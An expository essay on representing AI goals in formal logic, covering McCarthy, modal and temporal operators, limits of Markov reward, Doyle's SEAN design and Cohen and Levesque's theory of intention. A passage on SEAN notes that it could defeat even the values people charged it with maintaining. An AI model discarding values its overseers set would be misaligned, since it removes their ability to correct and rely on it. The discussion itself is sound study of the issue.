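# Formalising goals in logic so that an AI system can reason about them

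## What it means to write a goal in logic, and why it is wanted

In artificial intelligence, a goal is a condition that a system has selected to bring about, such as a room at twenty degrees or a parcel at the right door. Engineers can give a system a goal by building it so that its behaviour tends towards that condition. They can also store a description of the condition inside the system, in a language it reasons in. Researchers who store goals this way have mostly chosen formal logic, because it has exact rules about what follows from what. They want the system to be able to reason about its own goals, including where a goal came from, whether it conflicts with another, which actions it justifies and when to give it up.

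A thermostat can be described as having a goal even though it contains no explicit statement of one. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that people may ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat, so long as doing so conveys real information about its state. In *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks*, the programmer who blogs as gigasquid (2012) reduces the example to three possible beliefs (the room is too hot, too cold or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. But that goal is part of the observer's description. The device contains a sensor and a switch, and nothing in it represents the goal in a form that another part of the device could examine. The same may be true of a neural network that has learned to balance a pole. Its designers scored its attempts during training, which produced numerical weights that turn sensor readings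 into motor commands. The network can use these weights to balance the pole without containing a statement of the goal.

Suppose instead that a heating controller stores three sentences: the room should be at twenty degrees; the owner set that goal; the goal lapses when nobody is home. Once the controller observes that the house is empty, it can infer that it may turn the heater off, and it can give that inference as the reason if the owner asks why the house is cold. The owner can change the goal by editing a sentence.

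### Two senses of "higher-order"

Reasoning about one's own goals is often called higher-order, which makes it easy to confuse with higher-order logic. *Higher-order reasoning about goals* is reasoning about the origin, conflicts, justification and revision of the system's own goals. *Higher-order logic* is a family of logics with a richer grammar than ordinary first-order logic. First-order logic can generalise over individuals ("every door is shut"), while higher-order logic can also generalise over properties and propositions ("these two doors have every property in common").

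A machine can be described in higher-order logic without reasoning about its own beliefs or goals, and it can represent its own goals without higher-order logic. McCarthy could not see how to define belief for machines in general with a first-order predicate, so he proposed a second-order one, β(W, M, B). It takes a world W, a machine M and a candidate predicate B, and it is true when B assigns the machine the beliefs that people would expect it to have in that world. This is higher-order logic because B, one of β's arguments, is itself a predicate. Yet an engineer could apply the definition to a thermostat, which does not reason about its beliefs. A program that stores "the owner set goal 3" in first-order logic, by contrast, already has a fact about one of its own goals.

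A logical theory can describe an agent that does not itself use logic. The survey *Formal Methods in DAI* (distributed artificial intelligence), by Singh, Rao and Georgeff, distinguishes logic as an internal language, in which the agent reasons, from logic as an external language, in which a designer specifies the agent and proves things about it. They would like to use one language for both purposes but doubt that this is possible, because an agent acting in real time needs a language that allows quick inference, whereas a designer needs one expressive enough to cover everything the agent might do.

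### The logical tools

A *modal operator* is a symbol that turns one sentence into another. For example, Des turns p into Des p, which means "the agent desires that p". Logicians usually explain such operators with *possible worlds*, the different ways things could be. Take three worlds: in one the door is shut and the light is on, in another the door is shut and the light is off, and in the last the door is open and the light is off. Suppose only the two shut-door worlds fit what the agent favours. Then "the agent desires that the door is shut" is true, because the door is shut in both of those worlds. "The agent desires that the light is on" and "the agent desires that the light is off" are both false, because the light is on in one of those worlds and off in the other, so the agent is indifferent about the light. In general, Des p is true at a world w exactly when p is true at every world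 that the desire relation links to w, meaning every world that fits what the agent favours at w.

With separate relations for belief, desire and intention, the same method can describe ordinary states of mind. Singh, Rao and Georgeff give the example of someone who desires to win the lottery eventually, intends to buy a ticket and does not believe that he will ever win. But if at least one world fits an agent's desires, the agent cannot desire both p and not-p, as people often do. They admit that this is a great simplification, and they reserve the word "goals" for desires that the agent has chosen and that are consistent and achievable. Under this method, an agent also believes every logical consequence of its beliefs and desires every logical consequence of its desires. For knowledge, this problem is called *logical omniscience*, and it is unrealistic because no real agent has time to work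 out all the consequences of what it knows.

*Temporal operators* specify when a condition holds. On a given course of events, F p means that p eventually holds, and G p means that p holds at every moment from now on. The goal "get charged, and never go on the stairs" becomes F charged ∧ G ¬stairs. The operators also nest, and their order matters. GF charged requires a robot to be charged again and again without end, whereas FG charged requires it to reach a full battery at some point and keep it full for ever, which would rule out doing much else.

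The *situation calculus*, which McCarthy introduced in the 1960s, handles change by naming situations. If S₀ is the present situation, then do(push, S₀) is the situation that results from pushing the door. We can then write a rule that the door is open in do(push, s) whenever it is unlocked in s. From that rule and the fact that the door is unlocked in S₀, a program can prove that the door is open in some reachable situation. The proof also gives a plan, since the situation it finds is do(push, S₀).

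These tools describe conditions and changes. For the system to talk about a goal as a goal, the designer has three options, which can be compared on "the door is shut":

- An operator: Goal Shut(door). The operator attaches to the sentence directly, as "desires that" does above.
- A predicate applied to a named sentence: Goal('Shut(door)'). The quotation marks turn the sentence into a name for itself, and Goal is an ordinary property that some sentences have.
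- A property of propositions, in higher-order logic: Goal(p), where the variable p ranges over propositions themselves.

To generalise, as in "Every goal I have came from my owner", the system needs a variable that stands for a goal. A bare operator provides none, a predicate provides one that ranges over sentences, and higher-order logic provides one that ranges over propositions. McCarthy named the same three options for belief. He wrote his 1979 paper as though sentences were the objects of belief, but remarked that he had since come to prefer propositions.

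Treating sentences as objects can make a theory inconsistent. Richard Montague proved in 1963 that this happens if the theory treats necessity as a predicate of sentences, contains enough arithmetic to refer to its own sentences, and keeps the usual modal laws, including that whatever is necessary is true and that whatever the theory proves is necessary. The arithmetic supplies a sentence D that is equivalent to "D is not necessary". If D were necessary, it would be true, and therefore not necessary. So the theory proves that D is not necessary. Because that statement is equivalent to D, the theory also proves D, and by the second law D is necessary, which is a contradiction.

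The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) relates Montague's theorem to the semantic paradoxes, such as the liar ("this sentence is false"). The theorem does not apply to a predicate for goals alone, because having a goal does not make it come true. It does apply to a predicate for knowledge, which designers will usually want in a system that reasons about its goals. Logicians can restore consistency by limiting the sentences to which the laws apply. Self-reference of this kind also causes trouble, through the related Löb's theorem, for an agent that must trust its successor's proofs.

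### What logic offers

Logic is useful for writing goals largely because its grammar can express their structure. A delivery robot may have the goals of not waking the baby (a negation), covering the parcels if it rains (a condition), delivering every parcel on the list, including any that the dispatcher adds later (a quantifier), and finishing before noon (a time). A goal written in logic can also be part of a larger statement about its priority, such as "Keeping quiet outranks being on time", or about its origin and revision, such as "The dispatcher set this goal and may cancel it".

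Goals written in logic can also be combined. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) shows why this matters using the example of a rat in a maze. The rat might have the goal of reaching a big cheese and a small blue one, or of reaching the big cheese and a small pink one, and each goal has its own best route. Averaging the two routes is not a way to get the rat to collect all three cheeses, because the averaged route might lead straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. The goals have to be combined before the route is planned. In logic, this only requires joining two sentences with "and".

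A program can also combine a goal written in logic with facts and rules about what actions do, and derive that it should act in a certain way. An engineer can check the derivation line by line before the robot moves. Afterwards the derivation serves as an explanation, and if the robot did something foolish, it helps the engineer find the false premise. But the derivation can't guarantee that its premises are true. If the robot has wrongly recorded that the baby is out of the house, it can validly prove that it may use the doorbell.

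McCarthy went further and argued that a capable robot needs facts about its own mental state. He made the argument in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), a review of a book by the physicist Roger Penrose, who had denied that computers could have either quality. McCarthy sketched a robot whose knowledge consists entirely of logical sentences. One region of its memory, which he called its consciousness, holds the sentences currently available for reasoning. The robot acts deliberately when it infers that it should do an action. Its actions include mental ones, such as fetching a sentence from the rest of memory, and observations of itself.

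McCarthy lists the self-observations that such a robot requires. It must observe its goal structure and form sentences about it. It must observe its intentions, because these let it set possibilities aside. For example, a robot that intends to take the stairs need not consider whether the lift works. It must keep track of how it reached its beliefs, because most of the important ones will come from reasoning that later information can overturn, and it should be able to answer the question "Why don't I believe P?". It must also notice what it does not know. To conclude that it cannot work out someone's telephone number and had better look it up, the robot has to establish that a certain sentence does not follow from anything in its memory. An inconsistent theory implies every sentence, so showing that one sentence does not follow amounts to showing that the theory is consistent, and by Gödel's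 theorem the robot cannot fully do this from within the theory. McCarthy therefore settled for the conditional conclusion that the sentence does not follow if the theory is consistent.

No experiment supports this argument about design. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), McCarthy offered fragments of a language for such facts and acknowledged that programs with this kind of consciousness did not yet exist. Jon Doyle wanted them too, and in 1980 he had designed a program that inspects its own reasons. McCarthy also conceded that "Purity is inefficient" when discussing his all-logic robot.

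### Whether a number would do instead

The main rival to writing goals in logic is reinforcement learning, which expresses the goal as a numerical reward. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. It learns to maximise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* of 2004 is that this covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues went further, proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities can all be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. If they are right, a designer doesn't need to write goals as sentences, because an agent that would benefit from reasoning about its goals will learn to do so.

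Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the older hypothesis mathematically in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learner, Bob, only by choosing rewards. The rewards had to be *Markov*, meaning that each depends only on the latest step. One way for Alice to specify a task is to list the acceptable *policies* (rules that assign an action to each state). The researchers asked whether, for every such list, some reward makes exactly those policies optimal.

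Their counterexample has two states and two actions, and Alice wants each action taken in exactly one of the states. One can picture a walled garden with a north gate and a south gate. Bob has to go out and come back, and Alice does not mind which gate he leaves by as long as he returns by the other. Write r(out, N) for the reward for leaving by the north gate, and so on. The two acceptable trips have the values

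r(out, N) + γ·r(back, S) and r(out, S) + γ·r(back, N),

and the two unacceptable trips have the values

r(out, N) + γ·r(back, N) and r(out, S) + γ·r(back, S).

The two acceptable trips have the same total value as the two unacceptable ones, because both pairs contain the same four terms. Whatever numbers Alice picks, the acceptable trips cannot both be worth more than the unacceptable ones. If she gives both acceptable trips the highest value, all four trips tie. In logic, she can write the task in one line as "Bob leaves by the north gate if and only if he returns by the south gate."

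A Markov reward has to score each choice separately, which limits the tasks it can express. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) includes a proof of the general condition. A set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward only if each state can be given a list of permitted actions such that the set contains exactly the policies that always choose from these lists. In the garden example, both gates have to be on both lists, which also permits the trips that Alice wanted to exclude. A Markov reward can't express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid for the same reason.

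Such tasks are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer of the sets a reward could express. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Perhaps more importantly in practice, they showed that a task can be expressible in each of several environments while no single reward expresses it in all of them. Alice therefore has to know which environment Bob will face when she chooses a reward, whereas a logical sentence about gates means the same in any garden that has them.

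The defenders of reward have a good reply, which is to let Bob remember. If "coming back" splits into "coming back after leaving by the north gate" and "coming back after leaving by the south gate", Alice can simply pay him for using the other gate, and the counterexample is gone. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, who include David Abel, worked out exactly what a Markov reward demands of a goal. They treat the goal as a preference among histories, or among gambles over histories. Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility. If a goal meets those four, some reward always expresses it, provided that the reward may depend on the whole history. A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, which lets the value u of a history break up step by step:

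u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h).

Here t is a first step, h is the rest of the history, and γ(t) is a discount that may vary with the step. Adding the same first step to the start of two histories may weaken the preference between them but must not reverse it. The garden task breaks this rule because which second gate is better depends on Bob's first gate.

An agent would find it far too hard to learn from a memory of its whole history, but it often needs to remember only a little. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), an agent earns a reward of 1 for visiting a coffee machine and then an office. Its position on the grid doesn't determine whether it has earned the reward, because being in the office counts only after the coffee. A *reward machine*, a small diagram of stages attached to the agent, records whether the coffee stop has happened.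 *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that this gives the agent just enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so that standard learning algorithms work. Some of the work in this line starts with a goal written in logic and translates it into a reward for the learner. *Rewarding Behaviors*, for example, attaches rewards to formulas of temporal logic and has an algorithm add the necessary memory to the state.

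Some goals cannot be expressed even this way. No reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because whenever a mixture of actions is optimal, each action in it is also optimal by itself. Adding memory does not change this. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a hard limit on an average, such as "be as fast as possible while keeping expected damage below this level", can also violate the standard axioms. Several rewards together express more than a single reward does, but by their analysis, using them violates at least one of the axioms. In their comparison of goal languages, Abel and Ho rate temporal logic as more expressive than Markov reward, but rate the plain first-order goals of classical planning as equally expressive.

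The garden example shows only that a memoryless reward over a fixed set of states fails, not that reward fails in general. The stronger reason for writing goals in logic is that a reward number leaves out information about the goal. As Abel and Ho point out, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, since one can rescale the numbers without changing which behaviour is best. An agent that receives a 7 cannot tell from it who wanted the outcome, whether the goal was provisional, or what should happen when the reason for the goal disappears. A reward-maximising agent might still learn such things if doing so increased its reward, and the garden example gives no evidence against this. Abel and colleagues left open whether reward can induce the right kinds of thinking as well as the right behaviour. A designer who writes the goal as a logical sentence can proceed without settling that question, but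 must state the goal correctly and build a system that can reason with it quickly enough.

Designs that take on this work differ mainly in how they answer four questions. The thermostat gives a baseline for each.

1. **How does the designer write the goal?** It may be an operator, a named sentence, a proposition, a rule or a plan. On the thermostat it is the position of a dial.
2. **What can the system say about the goal?** It might be able to state the goal's origin, its rank or its conflicts with other goals, or only that it has the goal. The thermostat can say nothing.
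3. **What justifies an action?** The system might need a proof that the action achieves the goal, a proof that the action is permitted, or just a reason that no stronger reason defeats. In the thermostat a switch closes, and there is no justification to inspect.
4. **What may change the goal?** The answer could be success, impossibility, a more important goal, a surprise in the world, a person's instruction or the system's own reflection. For the thermostat it is a hand on the dial.

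## A program that records the reasons for its own desires: Doyle's 1980 design

In his MIT doctoral dissertation, *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection*, Doyle (1980) designed a program called SEAN that records why it holds each of its beliefs, desires and intentions. When SEAN decides what to do, it can look up these reasons, argue against them, and give up a desire whose reasons no longer hold. Doyle built and tested parts of the program but never had all of it running.

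### Why a program should reason about its own reasoning

Doyle argues that because the world changes, a machine must adapt to survive. It can change its surroundings or itself, but to do either well it must think first. Thinking takes effort and can go wrong, so the machine must also plan its thinking. Doyle gives the example of a man who wants to build a hut and works out which clays he knows of and how to carry them before he considers where to build. The best site is on a flood plain, where adobe would be a waste of effort and thatch would work better. Even if all his thoughts about clay were correct, he should have chosen the site first.

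This problem is worse for programs, because a body of facts supports a huge number of conclusions and seldom indicates which are worth drawing. Most AI programs of the 1970s kept whatever guidance they had in code that they could not reason about. Doyle mentions robot bank robbers written in PLANNER, an AI programming language, which would trip over a pot of gold on the way to the bank and then rob the bank anyway. Such a program has no usable record of the robbery's purpose, so it cannot infer that the gold makes the robbery unnecessary.

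Doyle thinks the hardest part of deciding what to do is choosing between reasons that have no common measure. The hut-builder, now old, has to divide his farm among his children. Equal shares would be fairest, but the strongest child will demand the best land. The father has also promised the apple tree to his first daughter, and he owes extra land to the son who will look after his wife. Doyle describes such choices as right against right. If a program gives every reason a numerical weight, it has to rank fairness against promises and promises against safety, even if its designer has no grounds for the ranking, and the total doesn't show which reasons decided the choice.

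He also uses a medical example to criticise MYCIN, a diagnosis program that combined the numerical strengths of its rules. A swollen face is evidence that the body is retaining sodium, and sodium retention is evidence of cirrhosis of the liver, but a swollen face is evidence against cirrhosis. A program that passes fixed strengths along this chain will wrongly treat a swollen face as evidence for cirrhosis. The example is a stronger objection to fixed strengths than to numbers in general, because a probability model can let the weight of one finding depend on the others. Such a model does not help much with the farmer, whose difficulty is not uncertainty about the facts.

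Doyle objects to decision procedures that force a single scale on a program from the start, but he does not forbid rankings. He can therefore accept the reply, from a defender of numbers, that the farmer will divide the land somehow and that his choice will amount to a ranking. Doyle lets a program adopt a universal scale if it decides to, and he even counts "I couldn't think of anything else to do, so I flipped a coin" as an acceptable reason. In SEAN, a judgement that one reason outweighs another can apply to a single case, and the program keeps a record of it.

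### Desires and intentions in place of goals

SEAN's basic unit is the theory, a named set of axioms in a variant of first-order logic. Because theories have names, one theory can contain statements about another. Suppose that the concept Raining describes a state of affairs in which it is raining, and that R1, R2 and R3 are copies of it. SEAN's overall theory of itself might then contain

BELIEF(R1), DESIRE(R2), INTENTION(R3),

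which mean that it believes it is raining, desires that it rain, and intends that it rain. This is the predicate method of writing goals, applied to a named theory instead of a named sentence. The overall theory also contains a name for itself, so SEAN can state facts about the whole program, such as whether a possible new belief is consistent with everything it now believes.

Doyle left a GOAL predicate out of this list after looking for a definition of "goal" in the technical literature and finding that authors used the word sometimes for desires and sometimes for intentions. A desire is satisfied however its condition comes about, but an intention requires the agent to act on it. If someone wants the lawn watered and it rains, the desire is satisfied, but an intention to water the lawn has not been carried out. Desires can also be stronger or weaker, while intentions have only an order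 in which the agent means to carry them out. Doyle separates strength from tenacity, which is how hard the program resists giving an attitude up. The program may pursue a stronger desire first, yet abandon it more readily than a weaker one.

The distinction gives the program four ways to classify an effect of its actions:

| | Intended | Not intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Desired** | The normal case | A lucky accident |
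| **Not desired** | Action under compulsion | An error or unwanted side effect |

SEAN would use this classification to improve its plans. After a lucky accident, it might write a new procedure to produce the effect on purpose, and after an error it would repair the old one. Doyle points out that the classification is too coarse, because it treats not desiring an effect as desiring its opposite. He also admits that most of the plans in his dissertation do little to show why desires should be distinguished from intentions, since they proceed step by step through intentions. Desires help most with hard problems that have several possible solutions, because the program can keep a desire for each partial result and use what it learns while pursuing one to satisfy another.

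### How a reason is stored

When people infer Q from P, they usually call P the reason for Q. Doyle instead uses "reason" for the record of the inference step, so the program can accept P and still object to inferring Q from it.

A component called the Reason Maintenance System stores these records and works out which statements the program currently holds. Doyle had called an earlier version the Truth Maintenance System, and he changed the name partly because it "has nothing to do with truth". A statement is *in* if the program has a currently valid reason for it, and *out* otherwise. Each ordinary reason for a statement N consists of two lists, I and O:

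the reason (I, O) is valid exactly when every statement in I is in and every statement in O is out.

N is in when at least one of its reasons is valid. The system also does not allow circular support, so two statements cannot be in only because each supports the other.

The second list lets the program make assumptions. Doyle's example is an office scheduler that assumes a meeting will be on Wednesday. The reason for this assumption has an empty first list and a second list containing only "the meeting is not on Wednesday", so the assumption stands as long as the program has no reason to reject it. From the assumption and a rule about regular commitments, the scheduler infers that the meeting will start at one o'clock. It then finds another engagement at that time, which gives it a reason for "the meeting is not on Wednesday". That statement goes in, so "the meeting is on Wednesday" goes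 out, and "the meeting is at one o'clock" goes out with it. The scheduler has deleted nothing, so if someone cancels the other engagement, the original plan comes back without new reasoning.

SEAN applies the same device to the reasons themselves. Whenever it records an inference J, it also creates the statement DEFEATED(J), and J supports its conclusion only while DEFEATED(J) is out. To attack J, SEAN constructs a reason for DEFEATED(J). It can defeat this new reason in the same way, and so on. SEAN holds every belief, desire and intention only because of some reason, so it can abandon any of them by defeating all the reasons for it.

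The maintenance system handles only beliefs, so Doyle represented desires and intentions as beliefs about what the program desires and intends. He had come to doubt this approach by the time he finished the dissertation.

### A decision with two conflicting reasons

SEAN's values are in its *policies*, which are intentions about how to reason in certain circumstances. Two of Doyle's examples are to visit George whenever one is in New York and to buy books whenever one is there. When the traveller is deciding what to do next, each policy suggests an option and gives a reason for it, but neither compels the traveller to do anything on arrival. Policies can also give reasons against an option. For example, a policy of doing one task before another gives a reason against starting the second while the first is unfinished.

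Suppose SEAN is in New York with time for only one of the two, and has a policy of putting friends before shopping. The deliberation then goes as follows.

1. SEAN finds the policies that apply to the situation.
2. The first policy adds the option of visiting George and a reason for it, A. The second adds the option of buying books and a reason for that, B.
3. The third policy applies because A and B conflict. It adds a reason, C, for the statement DEFEATED(B). C is valid only while A is.
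4. Only the visit now has an undefeated reason in its favour, so SEAN forms the intention to visit George.

Then SEAN learns that George is away, which is a reason for DEFEATED(A). The statuses change like this:

| Reason | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| A, for visiting George | Valid | Defeated |
| C, for putting George first | Valid | No longer valid, because it depends on A |
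| B, for buying books | Defeated by C | Valid again |

SEAN can now decide to buy books without reconsidering or changing its policy on whether friends matter more than shopping.

The record can matter even when the action stays the same. In Doyle's example, a robot called Robbie is deciding whether to hold a door for a woman behind him. His first reason is chivalry, but he defeats it by thinking that a modern woman may find chivalry insulting. He then holds the door for another reason, ordinary politeness towards one's peers. If Robbie travelled back to the early twentieth century, the change of period would defeat the objection and restore chivalry as a reason, so he would still hold the door but would explain himself differently.

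Without the policy about friends, A and B would both stand and SEAN would have a dilemma. For such cases, the design includes *second-order deliberation*, in which the program deliberates about its own deliberation, with separate options and policies. For instance, it can consider whether to decide now or keep looking for reasons.

This raises the worry that SEAN will deliberate about deliberating for ever. It can avoid this regress because primitive procedures carry out most of its steps without any deliberation. Doyle calls the plans that SEAN does reflect on the "tip of the iceberg". But SEAN is not guaranteed to avoid the regress, because the reason records determine which side is ahead at any moment without limiting how many further objections the policies may produce.

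### Changing its own values

A policy may last only as long as a particular plan. Doyle imagines a plan for giving a talk that includes a policy of answering hard questions with "I don't know" rather than thinking on one's feet. Policies with no time limit are the program's permanent values. One desire is stronger than another if SEAN has a policy of preferring to work on the first.

SEAN can therefore change its values by the same method it uses for everything else. It deliberates about whether to adopt a new permanent policy or defeat an old one, and its other policies supply the reasons on each side. It gives up a desire in the same way, by defeating the reasons for it. When its beliefs conflict, it traces their reasons back to the underlying assumptions and uses its policies to decide which assumption to give up.

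Doyle wanted an intelligent machine to be able to change anything about itself, "whether 'built-in' or not". He saw a danger in this, and proposed giving the machine initial values that would keep it from lightly changing itself out of existence. It should also take responsibility for any conditions people had charged it with maintaining. But if those values are policies like the others, SEAN can defeat them too. A designer can make a particular value hard to argue against, but the design can't guarantee that SEAN will keep it.

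### How much of SEAN existed

By May 1980 the Truth Maintenance System was in use in many programs, but Doyle had not fully implemented its successor. He had used small problems to test several versions of the part that carries out intentions, all simpler than the one he describes. The deliberation method had received its first tests inside that part. He or others had tried some of the techniques for deliberate self-change, but some remained completely untested.

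He gave three causes: lack of time, his own confusion about how to build the databases, and inadequate computers. He guessed offhand that recording every reason takes about a hundred times as much memory as a conventional program uses. Some of his programs spent fifteen minutes of processor time on trivial problems and then ran out of address space, even though they made no wasted inferences. He thought testing the full design would need machines a thousand times larger.

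Doyle argued that recording reasons was worth the extra computation. A program that discards its reasons has to search blindly when something goes wrong, and the computation this takes grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Keeping the reasons multiplies the computation by a large fixed factor, but he expected the total to grow roughly in proportion to the problem's size. Computers passed his thousandfold mark long ago. His expectation about growth was the more important claim, and he had no complete program on which to measure it.

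### Self-knowledge in an agent driven by reward

Twenty-five years later, Schubert (2005), in *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, set out what a machine would need for "explicit self-awareness". It must have a detailed model of itself, including its history, abilities, goals and intentions. It must store this knowledge in a form that is easy to examine and be able to display it, preferably in ordinary language. It must also reason about this knowledge by the same methods it uses for everything else. An operating system that monitors itself does not qualify, because it lacks a self-model tied to general reasoning. SHRDLU, a program of the early 1970s that could explain its actions in English, does not qualify either because, in Schubert's view, it did not really understand its explanations.

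SEAN's design meets the requirements about storage and reasoning. Schubert also asks for a richer language, because much self-knowledge does not fit comfortably into first-order logic, such as "When I intend to do something, more often than not I do it." He also distrusts conclusions that rest only on missing information. If a household robot has no record of a phone call, it might assume that nobody called, but it may have been out of earshot. Schubert wants it to reason from explicit premises that it was awake and near the phone, that it hears the phone in those conditions, and that it remembers such things for days. Doyle had treated the program's memory of its own actions in much the same way. SEAN may conclude from a missing record that it did not take an action only if it also believes that it could not have taken the action without forming an intention.

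Liu and Schubert (2011), in *Towards Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents*, built an agent with some of this self-knowledge but a very different source of motivation. The agent, called ME for "Motivated Explorer", lives in a small simulated world with a home, a school, a gym, a company and a plaza. It describes the world and itself in logic, and can represent what it or another agent knows or wants. But it chooses what to do by looking a few actions ahead, adding up the expected rewards and penalties along each path, and taking the first action on the best path. It then plans again.

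ME therefore uses the single scale that Doyle rejected. Eating earns four points for each degree of hunger, so a meal at ME's initial hunger level of 4 earns 16 points, while playing the piano earns 3. Answering a user's question earns 10 points, plus another 50 for reaching a state in which the user knows the answer, and leaving a question unanswered loses 20. ME can compare music with food because its designers fixed how many points each earns. They gave it no way to revise these values, although they list learning from experience as future work.

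ME's self-knowledge relies on a rule about missing information. If ME has no record that it is bored, it concludes that it is not, on the assumption that it knows all such facts about itself. It does not extend this assumption to facts about others that it cannot observe. When a user asked whether another character, Guru, knew whether ME liked pasta, ME answered that it did not know. It did say that Guru knows whether Guru knows Tweety, because it assumes that other agents also know about themselves. Users in the published exchanges ask ME about facts and who knows them. They never ask why it did something or why it wants something, which are the questions that SEAN's records were meant to answer.

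Liu and Schubert compared three versions of the agent ME. ME begins without money and unable to cook or swim, so it has to work and take lessons before it can enjoy some of the larger rewards. The first version had all its faculties. The second chose at random among the available actions. For the third, they distorted ME's expected rewards so that it pursued only eating pasta it had cooked itself, and then scored it with the original rewards.

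| Version | Actions per run | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faculties | 40 | 1,260.85 | 1,204.5 to 1,389 |
| Random choice | 40 | −627.65 | −1,465 to −56 |
| Single goal | About 14 | 193 | 187 to 197 |

The random version could not look ahead at all, so it shows that planning helps but not how much of the benefit comes from self-knowledge. A fairer test would keep the planning and remove only the facts about ME.

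The single-goal runs are also much shorter than the others. The full version earned about 32 points per action and the single-minded one about 14, so its advantage per action is a little over twofold, compared with more than sixfold in total points. *Combining Self-Motivation with Logical Planning And Inference in a Reward-Seeking Agent*, by Liu and Schubert, describes an earlier and smaller world in which the single-minded agent earned more per action. An agent that cared only about getting a drink scored 61 points in 5 actions, about 12 per action, while the full version averaged 181.3 points over 20 actions, about 9 per action. The totals do show that an agent with many sources of reward can keep earning after a single-minded one has finished.

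ME can also do conventional planning if its designers choose suitable rewards. It solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in the fewest possible moves, taking about a third of a second with three disks and 55 seconds with four. In a task of finding and delivering two coloured balls on a ten-by-ten grid, it succeeded in about 12 minutes on average. Three specialised planners ran out of time or memory on that task, but they had the harder job of working out in advance what to do in every contingency. On a nine-by-nine grid, one of these planners only had to plan as it went along, and it was faster than ME.

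ME plans again after every action, so it can leave a plan that is still working to pursue a new opportunity. Liu and Schubert regard this as an advantage over agents based on the ideas of the philosopher Michael Bratman. Those agents commit to a plan, which leaves them fewer possible futures to consider.

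## Intention as a goal that persists: Cohen and Levesque, Rao and Georgeff

Bratman's theory of intention starts from the fact that people have limited time to think. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that an intention is more than a strong desire, because by forming one a person settles a question and can stop thinking about it. Munindar Singh's *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* (1991) gives the example of a traveller committed to being at the airport at six. During the day, she doesn't have to keep considering plans that would put her in a neighbourhood café at that hour.

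Bratman described three roles for intentions. An intention poses a problem, since the traveller has to work out how to reach the airport. It rules out conflicting options, such as a meeting across town at half past five. It also leads her to check whether she is succeeding, so if no taxi stops she walks to a better corner or asks a friend for a lift.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque (1990) expressed these roles in logic in *Intention is choice with commitment*. They defined intention in terms of belief, choice and time, mainly by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. According to Creel's (2005) master's thesis on the theory, *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Cohen and Levesque meant the logic as a specification for designers, not for agents to use in reasoning about their own minds.

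### From chosen worlds to intention

In this logic, a possible world is a single course of events from the past into the future. BEL p is true when p holds in every world that fits the agent's beliefs. The agent chooses some of those worlds, and GOAL p is true when p holds in every chosen world.

This use of "goal" is wider than the ordinary one. The agent chooses only among worlds that fit its beliefs, so everything it believes holds in all the chosen worlds. An agent that believes the earth is round therefore has the "goal" that the earth is round. Some later authors rename the operator "choice" for this reason.

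To get closer to an ordinary goal, Cohen and Levesque add that the agent must think the condition does not hold yet. Using the temporal operators F ("eventually") and G ("from now on"), they define an *achievement goal*:

LATER p = ¬p ∧ F p

A-GOAL p = BEL ¬p ∧ GOAL(LATER p).

A robot with the achievement goal of having a key believes that it doesn't have the key, and has chosen only futures in which it gets one. But it might choose differently a moment later. A *persistent goal* adds the commitment:

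P-GOAL p = A-GOAL p ∧ [(BEL p ∨ BEL G¬p) BEFORE ¬GOAL(LATER p)].

Here "α BEFORE β" means that if β ever becomes true, α has become true by then. So the agent has an achievement goal that it will not give up until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

An intention is a persistent goal about the agent's own conduct. To state it, Cohen and Levesque use HAPPENS for what the agent is about to do and DONE for what it has just done. A semicolon means "and then", and a question mark tests whether a condition holds at that moment. Intending an action a is

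INTEND a = P-GOAL(DONE((BEL(HAPPENS a))?; a)).

The agent is committed to having done action a immediately after believing it was about to do a. The belief condition prevents accidents from counting as carrying out an intention, as when a robot rings a doorbell by rolling backwards into it.

For intending a condition p, the formula is longer:

INTEND p = P-GOAL(∃e DONE([BEL ∃e′ HAPPENS(e′; p?) ∧ ¬GOAL ¬HAPPENS(e; p?)]?; e; p?)).

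In words, the agent is committed to having done something, e, that ended with p true. Just before doing e, it must have believed that it was about to bring p about in some way, and its choices must not have ruled out doing so through e. Suppose a robot sets out to wake its owner by ringing a bell, having chosen only futures in which it knocks nothing over. On the way it knocks over a vase, and the crash wakes him. The robot has not done what it intended, because its choices had ruled out waking him that way.

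Two of Bratman's roles follow fairly directly. If the robot tries to get the key and knows it has failed, it keeps the goal and can try again, because it still believes neither that it has the key nor that it never will. Because its chosen worlds must fit its beliefs, it also cannot intend to do one thing and then another while believing that the first will make the second impossible. The role of posing a problem is harder to capture, because an agent could keep a goal and never act on it.

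### A goal held for a reason

A plain persistent goal is too stubborn. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, a set of course slides, point out that an agent may adopt one goal only as a means to another, and should be able to abandon the first once it has achieved the second. Cohen and Levesque allow for this with a goal held relative to a reason q:

P-R-GOAL(p, q) = A-GOAL p ∧ [(BEL p ∨ BEL G¬p ∨ BEL ¬q) BEFORE ¬GOAL(LATER p)].

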